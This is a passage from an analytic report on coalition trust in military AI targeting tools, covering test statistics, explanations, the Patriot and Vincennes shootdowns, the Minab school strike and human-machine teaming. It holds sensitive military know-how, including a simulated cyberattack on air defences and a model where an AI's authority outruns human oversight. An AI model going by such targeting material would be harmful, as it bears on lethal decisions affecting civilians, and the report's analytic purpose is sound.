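A tool that fails one time in eight could therefore still get through twenty problems without a failure, and DASH 2 had only about that many. That failure rate may be acceptable for tanker routes that a planner will check anyway, but hardly for targets. Failures during the test raise the upper bound on the true failure rate. If a tool produced viable plans for 97 of 100 independent problems, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7.6 percent.

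It is tempting to count the 6,000 options from DASH 2 as 6,000 trials, which would give a far lower bound. But they averaged 300 for each problem, and options for the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. If the software ignores cloud, every infrared weapon it proposes for a cloudy target will be wrong, and no number of options for targets under a clear sky will reveal the fault. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

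effective n = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of options, m is the number of options per problem, and ρ measures how similar the results for one problem are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With N = 6,000 and m = 300, the effective sample size is 20 when ρ = 1, and only about 194 even when the results are weakly related (ρ = 0.1).

The problems may also resemble each other, because the scenarios for the July 2026 round reflect one team's idea of a war. Veteran operators at the Las Vegas centre, with more than 50 years' experience between them, wrote those scenarios. At the pace of DASH 2, a crew could get through 300 problems in about 15 hours, which is practical. Writing 300 problems that differ in the ways that matter, such as terrain, weather, equipment and enemy tactics, would be harder.

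The bound also applies only if the operation presents the same mix of problems as the test, and an enemy will try to change that mix. If it discovers that a tool fails to account for cloud cover, it can move its launchers on cloudy days, and a fault that affected 1 percent of test problems could then affect most of the real ones. Ordinary trials don't protect against this, however many are run, so testers have to search deliberately for weaknesses (red-teaming) and report separately how the tool performed under attack.

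### Explanations and uncertainty signals

Hundreds of trials take time, and a coalition may have to use a partner's system at short notice. DAIS's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes US-UK research on this problem by IBM, universities and both countries' defence laboratories. The researchers argue that users can quickly learn when to trust a system if it is interpretable, meaning it reveals its knowledge, and uncertainty-aware, meaning it reveals the gaps in that knowledge.

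An ordinary image classifier has to choose from the labels it learned in training. Shown a type of vehicle that was absent from that training, it may label it a tank with 90 percent confidence and highlight the tracks as its explanation. An uncertainty-aware system would also flag the vehicle as unlike anything in its training data. For a partner whose equipment or terrain was missing from that data, this warning may be more useful than the explanation.

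The value of a system's warning flags depends on how well they separate good advice from bad. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the system flags 8 of those and 18 of the right ones, staff have 26 to check and only 2 errors remain among the 74 they accept unchecked. If the system flags nearly everything, staff will ignore the flags. If it flags nothing when many recommendations are wrong, it may be worse than having no flags. Testers can measure how often the system flags wrong recommendations and how often it flags right ones, and they should do so with unfamiliar data.

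DAIS also distinguishes six user roles and holds that the right explanation depends on the role. For example, a battle manager with a minute to decide needs a different explanation from an auditor with a month. In the programme's preference study, users favoured explanations by example for images, audio and sensor data. For text classification, they preferred LIME, a method that shows which words most influenced the result.

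An explanation that users like does not necessarily improve their decisions. To find out whether it does, researchers must compare the decisions of people with and without the explanation, and report results separately for right and wrong advice. The figures below are invented and assume a choice between two answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice chooses the right answer.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
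|---|---|---|
| People follow right advice | 80% | 90% |
| People follow wrong advice | 40% | 60% |
| Correct decisions if the tool is right 90% of the time | 78% | 85% |
| Correct decisions if the tool is right 60% of the time | 72% | 70% |

In this example, the explanation makes people more likely to follow the tool's advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. It improves decisions while the tool is accurate, so it would pass a test in good conditions. It makes decisions worse when the tool's accuracy falls below about 67 percent, which is most likely to happen when the enemy is jamming the tool's sensors. An explanation that helped people tell good advice from bad would raise the figures in the first row and lower those in the second.

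The available military evidence is mostly about confidence. DefenseScoop reports that tools in DASH 2 often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident, but it does not report whether the battle managers caught more of the bad options. The Air Force itself described the evidence from DASH 1 that the tools improved confidence as anecdotal. In the Israeli strike experiments, extra detail removed the preference for human intelligence, but the experiments do not show whether it led to better decisions.

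Explanations that mention something the user can verify probably do help. A planner who reads "This weapon needs a clear line of sight, and the forecast used is six hours old" knows what to look up. "Best match to the commander's intent" sounds just as reasonable but contains nothing the planner can check.

### Accepting another country's test

Allies who receive an American tool with a good test score are in a similar position to the Dutch before the Hawija airstrike, who had a target but could not verify it. These allies would need to know at least the following.

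| What a partner needs to know | Why | What the public accounts of DASH 3 give |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The partner may fight in other terrain, with other equipment | Time pressure, unclassified data, weather by hand |
| Number and variety of problems | A score means little without them | A few examples, no total |
| Criteria and judges | Armies differ over acceptable risk | Only the words "viable and tactically valid" |
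| Failures | The partner can avoid known weaknesses | No examples |
| Version | The test applies to one version of the software | No company names or version numbers |

The American government may well have all this information and could share it with Canada and Britain. But a list of the conditions in which a targeting tool fails would help an enemy, so that part of the test record, though the most useful, is also likely to be the most secret.

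Allies can avoid some of this difficulty by taking part in the tests. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the Las Vegas centre, said that the organisers deliberately keep the classification level low so that allies can join. Canadian and British operators in DASH 3 could see how hard the problems were and how the tools went wrong. Their governments will probably believe their reports more readily than an American press release. However, the low classification also means that the allies have seen the tools work only with approximate data.

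An ally could learn more by setting some of the problems. Norwegian officers, for example, could write 60 winter scenarios without showing them to the developers, watch the tool attempt them and judge the plans by Norwegian rules. If the tool passed all 60, and the scenarios were independent, Norway could conclude that the tool's failure rate in such conditions was probably below 5 percent, without seeing the software's code or the Americans' test record. The list of 52 decisions, which the Air Force has already given to allies, could help because two countries can compare results more easily if they agree on which decision they are testing.

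Four allied nations observed MASH, which is a weaker form of participation than taking part directly. They presumably learned how the tools fit together, but the official account doesn't mention them helping to choose problems or judge plans.

### Retesting after an update

A test result is evidence about the version tested. In the DASH sprints, developers sat near the operators and changed their code in response to complaints. That is a good way to improve software, but it makes early successes weak evidence about the final version. One company in DASH 2 learned that a single correction would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90. Testers would have to run the corrected version on new problems to confirm this, because a correction that solves the old ones can cause errors elsewhere.

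The Air Force wants to be able to replace one company's tool with another's, and its research laboratory has written software that passes data between them. Making tools interchangeable reduces dependence on any one supplier but multiplies the combinations that need testing. Three interchangeable tools for each of three decisions make 27 possible chains, and a tool that works well with the output of one earlier tool may handle another's incorrectly.

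Much of the retesting could take little staff time. A headquarters can keep a library of old problems, run the old and new versions on all of them overnight, and ask officers to judge only the plans that have changed. It also needs some fresh problems each time, since developers may have tuned the software to the familiar ones. A change in the input data can matter as much as a change in the code, for example when a partner connects a different radar or withdraws its satellite feed.

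Systems that learn during an operation, as DAIS expects military AI to do, are the hardest case. They change without anyone issuing an update, so allies would need to agree to either freeze the version in use or retest at fixed intervals.

The think tank CNAS (2025) calls for testing that is quick and frequent enough to keep up with the technology. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, agrees that the Pentagon should modernise its testing, but warns that gutting it could endanger soldiers and discourage them from adopting AI. The risk to adoption may be greater in coalitions, because an ally can decline to use the tool.

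### When the connection fails

Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises American forces to assume that most future operations will have poor or no connectivity, because enemies will jam signals, attack networks and disable satellites. Daniels recommends testing AI against battlefield conditions absent from its training.

A headquarters tool can fail in such conditions without alerting its users. If the link to a drone breaks, the map may still show a launcher at its last known position. At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be 10 kilometres away after 15 minutes. A useful test would cut the link without warning and record how soon the tool marks the position as old and whether it still recommends a strike. In a coalition, testers should also cut the link to only one partner, because two headquarters could then be looking at different maps while each believes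 the other sees the same one.

Forces can prepare for lost connections by running a smaller model on local equipment. But the smaller model is a different system, so a partner can learn little about it from the larger model's success in a data centre. Steckler reports that the best object detection models for small devices such as drones perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. A partner with a weak connection should therefore ask for test results from the model it will actually use.

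Some offline tools avoid the problem of old data because their information changes slowly. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) describes one that uses a 1985 tactics manual to answer fighter pilots' questions. Three Brazilian Air Force pilots rated its answers to five questions on a scale from 1 to 5 when it ran on three different language models. Two of the models averaged 4.67 on the question about the advantages of flying in pairs. These ratings are encouraging for a developer, but the pilots rated explanations on the ground, and nobody measured whether the tool improved their decisions in the air.

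## Which failures destroy trust, and can it be repaired?

The failures that do the most lasting damage to trust are probably those that a system's owner knew about beforehand or will not explain afterwards. If the owner publishes the cause of a mistake, partners can at least check the explanation. This is partly inference, because nobody seems to have measured an ally's trust in a military system before and after it helped to kill the wrong people. The evidence comes from official inquiries, what governments did after failures, and experiments that mostly used civilians.

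### The Patriot shootdowns

Tests that reveal a fault protect nobody if the results never reach the people who use the system. This happened with Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies the objects that its radar tracks, so its crews relied on automated classification long before Maven existed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

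The first of these was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. A Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent a coded query to the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should have replied automatically, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

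On 2 April a Patriot battery near Karbala, in Iraq, mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and reported it to its command centre, which also classified the aircraft as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. According to US Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. All three posts belonged to the same Patriot force and shared its training and known weaknesses, so their reports were less independent than they looked to the operators.

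| Type of fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them | The operators took it for a ballistic missile; no public explanation |
| Identification equipment | The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not show; the battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted backup | No public finding specific to this aircraft, though encrypted IFF worked poorly throughout the war |
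| Training | Drills covered generic threats, with little on false alarms or on Iraq's own weapons | No public finding specific to this crew; force-wide training had the same weaknesses |
| Procedure | Loose rules for firing in self-defence; communications equipment still in transit from the United States; air routes that ignored Patriot positions | Two batteries and a command centre reinforced each other's error |

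Most of the detail on the Tornado comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. It lists eight contributory factors, five of which concern Patriot and its crew. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed equipment on the aircraft and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the American one might think the British aircraft was mainly at fault. A partner without its own inquiry would have had to accept that emphasis.

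### Why the crews trusted Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, crews engaged only nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so trusting the system was less reasonable there than it would have been under heavy missile attack.

Let F be the number of friendly sorties, f the chance that a sortie ends in a mistaken engagement, and H the number of engagements against real missiles. The share of engagements directed at friends is then

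fF / (fF + H)

Patriot's two mistakes in 41,000 sorties make f about 0.005 percent, but with H = 9, the share of engagements against friendly aircraft is 2/11, or 18 percent. If the enemy had fired 1,000 missiles and f had stayed the same, the share would have been 0.2 percent. The calculation is rough because not every sortie passed near a battery. Still, a partner who knew only the error rate per sortie would hardly have guessed that the share was so high.

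The Army also had warnings. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, according to Hawley, but developers did not fully correct the problem and crew training never covered it. Instructors taught crews to react quickly and to trust the system "without question". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened some of the operators' other skills, including keeping track of everything else in the air.

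This makes "automation bias" an accurate but incomplete diagnosis. The crews followed wrong advice, but they did so as they had learned to, and the people who knew the advice could be wrong had not told them. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the operators too much. The Army's own board of inquiry was blunter, calling Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

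### What changed afterwards

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists improvements that include satellite radios connecting Patriot battalions to higher headquarters and software that better identifies and classifies aircraft. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control and training scenarios to include surprises. Hawley's team spent several years working with the Army on both operator control and training. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that a cockpit warning appear whenever the IFF equipment fails.

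These changes match the causes that investigators found, which is a good sign, but they don't show whether pilots trusted Patriot again. UPI (2003) reports that White, in his last email home, listed avoiding Patriots among his top concerns. Pilots also had reason for their distrust. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery, apparently mistaking it for an enemy one. A year later, a senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that weak IFF between coalition aircraft and Patriot was still a "chink in our armour".

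The two governments handled the Tornado inquiry fairly well. The British board had access to American witnesses and praised the US Army's "excellent co-operation". It published its summary 14 months after the shootdown, whereas Central Command took 20 months to release its findings on White's death. But cooperation was uneven. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* records that Britain had trouble obtaining American technical data on the Tornado case in a usable format. After an American A-10 killed a British soldier, the British report came out 20 months after it was finished because the US was slow to declassify its own.

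Identifying aircraft in crowded skies remains difficult. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes how an American cruiser shot down one US Navy jet over the Red Sea in December 2024 and narrowly missed another. On 1 March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members survived. By the next day Kuwait had acknowledged the mistake, and U.S. Central Command had thanked Kuwait's forces for their support in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026). The quick admission probably helped to repair trust, as did the crews' survival and the United States' need for Kuwait's help in a war that had just begun.

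### The Vincennes and the opposite mistake

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation, which had access to data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had reported a descending aircraft with a military code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

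Fogarty's findings support a narrower reading of the case than that of Kahn and colleagues, who treat it as one in which people rejected a machine's correct identification. Aegis displayed measurements but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. The altitude appeared as a number on a small screen, so operators had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at displaying changes in altitude more clearly. The military code may have come from a different aircraft at the airport that Flight 655 had just left, because an operator had left the IFF query aimed there. The crew had been fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an attack, and Fogarty thought that stress had led them to distort what they read.

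The Vincennes crew misread the data under pressure rather than distrusting the system. An order to trust the machine more would not have helped an operator who believed it showed a descending aircraft, and at Karbala such an order would have made matters worse. A clearer altitude display might have helped the Vincennes crew. The Patriot crews needed to know how often their system misclassified friendly aircraft.

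### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed it to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

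The building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that it was walled off from the compound at some point between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the site had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. Anyone who compared old and recent images could have seen the change.

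The American government has been much less clear about its responsibility. According to The Intercept (2026), President Trump said on 7 March that the strike "was done by Iran". Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In early July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released its inquiry's findings. By 23 October the Pentagon had still not announced a release date.

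Everything else about the cause comes from anonymous officials. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the internal investigation pointed to American responsibility, and that officials thought human error a likelier cause than new technology. Bloomberg later spoke to people involved in the review, and EconoTimes summarises what they said:

- Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
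- Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day.
- Some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.
- Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site.

The first of these is the best supported because it fits the satellite images and several outlets reported it. The claim about overconfidence is the hardest to check from outside.

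### Was AI to blame?

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* takes the other side of the dispute. According to the article, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless somebody compared new satellite photos with old ones. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

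These accounts disagree less than the headlines suggest. They all begin with an outdated record, and none reports that Maven ordered the attack. They disagree about whether Maven made people less likely to question the record. Petraeus's remark doesn't settle that, because someone who approves a recommendation after a few seconds has also made the final decision.

Staff cuts could explain the failure without any automation bias. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian protection teams by 90 percent. These teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military and list schools and other sites that forces must not strike. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, a team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one, and only a handful of posts were restored for the war.

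American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). If properly checking a target takes two hours, which is only a guess, checking 1,000 would take ten people 25 working days. Many of the first day's targets had presumably been on a list for some time, so a full team might have been able to check them all before the strikes.

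Maven matters to this explanation mainly because of its speed. Bloomberg's sources said it cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. A slower process would have used the same outdated record but might have produced a list short enough to check. To show that Maven also made staff less careful, investigators would need figures on how often people questioned doubtful records with and without the software, and none are public.

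The inquiry has gone slowly. According to lawmakers cited in a CNN story that Egypt Independent republished, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and Central Command then held on to it. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) adds that leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency had earlier reviewed strikes on Iranian nuclear sites without being asked. That review undermined Trump's account of their success, and the agency's director later lost his job, which may have discouraged analysts from volunteering another review. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) shows that members of Congress were still asking for the inquiry's findings in July.

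### More AI as the remedy

Central Command has meanwhile worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information and must review planned targets more strictly before a strike.

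If an outdated record was the cause, this is a sensible response. Software can compare thousands of pairs of satellite images without getting tired, and it might find changes such as a new wall or a playground. But the check is useful only if its evidence is independent of the original record. Software that consults the same database will still find the school listed as a military facility. Maven also cannot correct the official databases, so an error it flags for one planner may remain there for the next, or for an ally that receives the same data.

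Automated checks can also introduce automation bias. Planners who once knew that nobody had checked a record may now take the absence of a warning as proof that the record is current. Whether the change reduces errors overall depends on how many outdated records the software misses and how much human checking it replaces. Central Command has published neither figure.

### What the Somalia analysis can show

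One failure can't show whether AI generally makes strikes more or less dangerous to civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, published by Airwars in November, Shabibi (2026) studies the question in Somalia, where American special forces began using Project Maven's algorithms in December 2017. Shabibi finds that civilian harm increased after AI arrived and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. The Intercept published a version under the starker title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

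A rise in civilian deaths after December 2017 does not show that AI caused it. Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier that year, and the campaign intensified. Suppose that strikes rose from 20 a year to 60 and each still killed an average of 0.2 civilians. Deaths would rise from 4 to 12 a year even if AI made no difference. Deaths per strike would be a better measure, but looser rules can raise that too.

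A stronger design would compare units that received Maven with similar units that did not:

effect of AI = (M₂ − M₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

Here M is civilian deaths per strike in the units with Maven, N is the same figure in the units without it, and 1 and 2 are the periods before and after Maven arrived. A change in rules or intelligence that affected both groups equally would cancel out. For example, if deaths per strike rose from 0.2 to 0.5 with Maven and from 0.2 to 0.4 without it, the estimated effect would be 0.1.

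Outsiders cannot do this calculation because the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified. Maven also reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in the same month, so there are few comparable campaigns without it. The Pentagon could do the calculation, or give an ally the data to do it. Until then, the conclusion to rely on is Shabibi's more modest one, that the public record from Somalia does not support advocates' claim that AI targeting has made strikes more precise.

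Shabibi also describes one strike in which AI's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim.

If Barakat is right, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was to treat that detection as evidence of a threat. A test of detection accuracy would count this case as a success, so an ally that saw only such tests would learn nothing about the danger. Allies also could not have learned from the case at the time, because Maven's part in it became public only in 2026.

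### How one country's failure reaches another

Allies who had no part in a strike may still have to answer for the system used in it. NATO uses its own version of Maven, and the American general Alexus Grynkewich leads both US European Command and NATO's military operations. In March, speaking about Minab as an American commander, he told Congress that there were "a number of safeguards in the system". European officers who use Maven also had an interest in whether he was right.

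The damage spreads partly through domestic politics. Ministers must defend their country's participation to voters, most of whom will not distinguish between two versions of the same software. The Dutch government was still apologising for Hawija ten years after the bombing. O'Connor reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the continuing confrontation with Iran had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November elections. Voters were reacting to the whole war, and nobody has separated the effect of Minab or of AI.

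Failures also change a partner's legal position. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of armed conflict requires. Under international law, a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act can share responsibility for it. Before Minab, an ally that supplied data or bases could say it knew of no particular problem with American target records. That would now be harder to argue, so its lawyers have good reason to ask what has changed. Without the Pentagon's findings, they can rely only on press reports. Suppliers can also face claims. The AI Incident Database lists a report of a lawsuit against Raytheon, which makes Patriot, over a friendly-fire death in Iraq.

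A coalition can lose its legitimacy even when a strike is lawful. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser says whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser says whether they should. A lawful strike may still divide the coalition or lose the cooperation of local people. Software that ranks targets by military value has no obvious way to account for these effects, and allies may disagree about whether a lawful strike should go ahead.

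All three mechanisms are plausible, but there is little evidence about how strong they are. No government seems to have withdrawn from Maven because of Minab. That could mean allies still trust the system, or that they rely on it and have no ready replacement.

### Repairing trust

The TIP model of how trust spreads, in which a person's trust is t = a / (a + b), also gives a rough idea of how long recovery takes. Suppose that each success adds 1 to a and that a failure adds x to b. The number of successes needed to restore trust to its earlier level is

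k = x × t / (1 − t)

If a failure counts twice as much as a success (x = 2), someone whose trust began at 0.5 needs 2 successes to recover from one failure, someone who began at 0.8 needs 8, and someone who began at 0.95 needs 38. Exaggerated claims for a tool can therefore make trust harder to restore after a failure. For a system like Patriot, which fired in eleven engagements in a whole war, most of the 38 successes would have to come from exercises and tests.

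In experiments, good performance restores trust slowly. In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. The participants' trust fell when a pump failed and took several runs to return.

Explaining a failure is a quicker but riskier way to repair trust. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues asked students to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs using an imperfect detector. Students who saw it make obvious errors distrusted it, even when it was more accurate than they were. Telling them why it might make mistakes increased their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted. A good explanation of Minab could likewise reassure allies whether or not the new checks work.

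Whether an apology helps depends on what people think went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), participants saw a job applicant accused of having filed an incorrect tax return for a client. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the applicant was accused of incompetence, but a denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. If evidence of guilt appeared later, however, applicants who had apologised were trusted more than those who had denied the accusation.

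After the Patriot shootdowns, the Army expressed regret for the deaths and listed improvements, but it called the system successful and admitted no failure of competence. After Minab, the president denied responsibility and later evidence suggested otherwise, which was the worse combination in the experiment. Governments have more at stake than participants judging a stranger, and more ways to check what they are told, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

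At least one study, *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (2022) by Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, has tested soldiers as well as civilians. Participants carried out a simulated house search with an artificial teammate that gave wrong advice halfway through. Both groups trusted the teammate more when it stated how uncertain it was. An apology helped trust recover among the civilians, but the researchers did not find that effect in the military group. Soldiers may be less influenced by a machine's apology, or the study may have missed a small effect. Each participant worked alone with the machine, so the experiment did not test how a commander, an adviser or an ally would react to hearing about the failure from someone else, although distrust spread especially easily between teams in the experiment by Duan et al.

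Showing an ally that the system has improved would probably persuade it more than an apology would. Central Command could let allied officers plant outdated records in a copy of its database, such as an entry for a barracks that has become a clinic, and count how many the new checks find. The officers could also watch what the planners do with a flagged record, because a warning would not have saved the school if nobody had time to read it.

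## What does human-machine teaming require, and what do partners add?

Human-machine teaming means arranging work so that people and machines depend on and adjust to each other in a shared task. Besides an accurate tool, a planner who gets a warning about a doubtful target needs to see what triggered it, and needs the time to investigate and the authority to take the target off the list. In a coalition, one country may own the data, another the aircraft, and a third may make the final decision, so partners have to negotiate conditions that a single headquarters could meet by itself.

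### Where the requirements come from

The basic ideas predate the current generation of AI. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) asked for observability, meaning that users can see what a machine is doing and what it will do next, and directability, meaning that they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to intervene.

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, began with how people coordinate and then asked what a machine would need in order to join in. They named four requirements:

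- The participants enter a Basic Compact, an agreement to work towards shared goals. It is often unspoken, and it obliges anyone who drops out to warn the others.
- They can predict each other's actions.
- They can direct each other, changing what the others do as conditions change.
- They maintain common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share.

Aircraft automation shows what happens when these requirements aren't met. When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate without the crew noticing until it can no longer do so. The pilots then take over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm set at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues found that these alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

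They also watched an Army exercise in which an important event appeared on the large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one member of his staff had noticed, so he telephoned to check. Everyone had access to the same information, but the commander did not yet know whether they had common ground. Sharing Maven's map likewise does not show whether users in different countries have common ground.

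The 2022 National Academies review uses Johnson and Bradshaw's definition of directability, which includes both influencing others and being influenced by them. A planner should be able to tell the software to stop considering a route, and the software should be able to prompt the planner to look again at a target. The committee thought researchers had focused too much on transparency and explanations and too little on this kind of exchange. It listed directability's effect on trust as a subject for research, so the case for directability rests more on expert judgement than on experiments.

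NATO's work on multi-domain operations, which combine land, sea, air, space and cyber forces, focuses more on roles and training. In *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control*, Saylam, Bakx and colleagues drew on earlier research, doctrine, interviews with NATO experts, and case studies of Maven and Ukraine's Delta system. They then presented their ideas at a workshop, described in *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level* by NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE). They want staff to learn how the whole system works, train in realistic conditions and keep practising the skills that the machine takes over. One workshop participant asked what exactly humans can do better. A headquarters has to answer that question before it can divide the work sensibly.

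Advice conflicts on how much machines should adapt. The NATO researchers want machines to learn the preferences of the people they work with, and roles and authority to shift as circumstances require. Klein and colleagues warned that a more adaptable machine may also be less predictable, and that operators may then be less willing to adapt to it. A planning tool that has learned how much risk one commander accepts could surprise the next commander, especially one from another country. Adaptation is safer when staff can see what the tool has learned and reset it.

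### One planning task, turn by turn

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a planner and an AI working on a shared task. In the scenario, a joint force plans to get aircraft past a coastal city's air defences by using an unknown software flaw to shut down the defenders' command servers for 60 minutes. Military and civilian services share the city's infrastructure, so the attack could also cut hospital data links and disrupt shipping control. The planner and the AI have an hour to assess proportionality by weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage.

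The AI supplies graphs of what would happen under different choices, with confidence bounds, while the planner marks civilian systems at risk and adds ethical constraints. With some invented detail, the exchange might go like this:

1. The AI proposes an attack at 02:00 and estimates that it would disrupt three civilian networks.
2. The planner recognises one of them as the link to an intensive care unit and marks it as protected.
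3. The AI offers a version that spares the link, but is now less confident that the servers will stay down for the full hour.
4. The planner asks how short the outage could be before the aircraft were in danger. The AI gives a range.
5. The planner takes the revised plan to a lawyer and the commander, along with the remaining doubts.

The planner supplies a fact that the AI lacked, and the AI shows the downsides of the correction. A tool that only ranked finished plans would not have shown them.

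Maathuis and Cools represent the partnership with six quantities, among them the planner's trust in the AI (T), how far the two share the same picture of the situation (S), and the authority that the AI holds (U). With their settings, authority changes at the rate

dU/dt = 0.45T + 0.35S − 0.25σ

where σ is the uncertainty of the environment. At the start T is 0.40, S is 0.25 and σ is 0.35, so the rate is 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18 and the AI gains authority. For the first 30 minutes all goes well. Human expertise and AI competence both grow, and the workload stays manageable. Then trust collapses faster than the oversight rules can reduce the AI's authority, which ends in an abrupt withdrawal.

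The equation helps explain the late reaction. When uncertainty is 0.35 and shared awareness stays at its low starting level, the last two terms cancel, so any positive trust keeps authority rising. Holding authority steady at the start would require a weight of about 0.76 on uncertainty, three times the one used. A designer could make that change, but the AI would then contribute less in the cases where planners most want help.

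The simulation is better as an illustration than as evidence. Its numbers don't come from measurements in a headquarters, and some of its assumptions are odd. The model makes military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority, so the case for the attack weakens when people take back control, even though disabling the air defences would be worth just as much whoever did the assessment. The workload equation, as printed, also seems to have a sign reversed, because it makes workload fall when people do more by hand. Another reason for caution is an experiment with a search and rescue robot, cited by Maathuis and Cools, in which structured learning helped people understand the machine but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

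### What partners add

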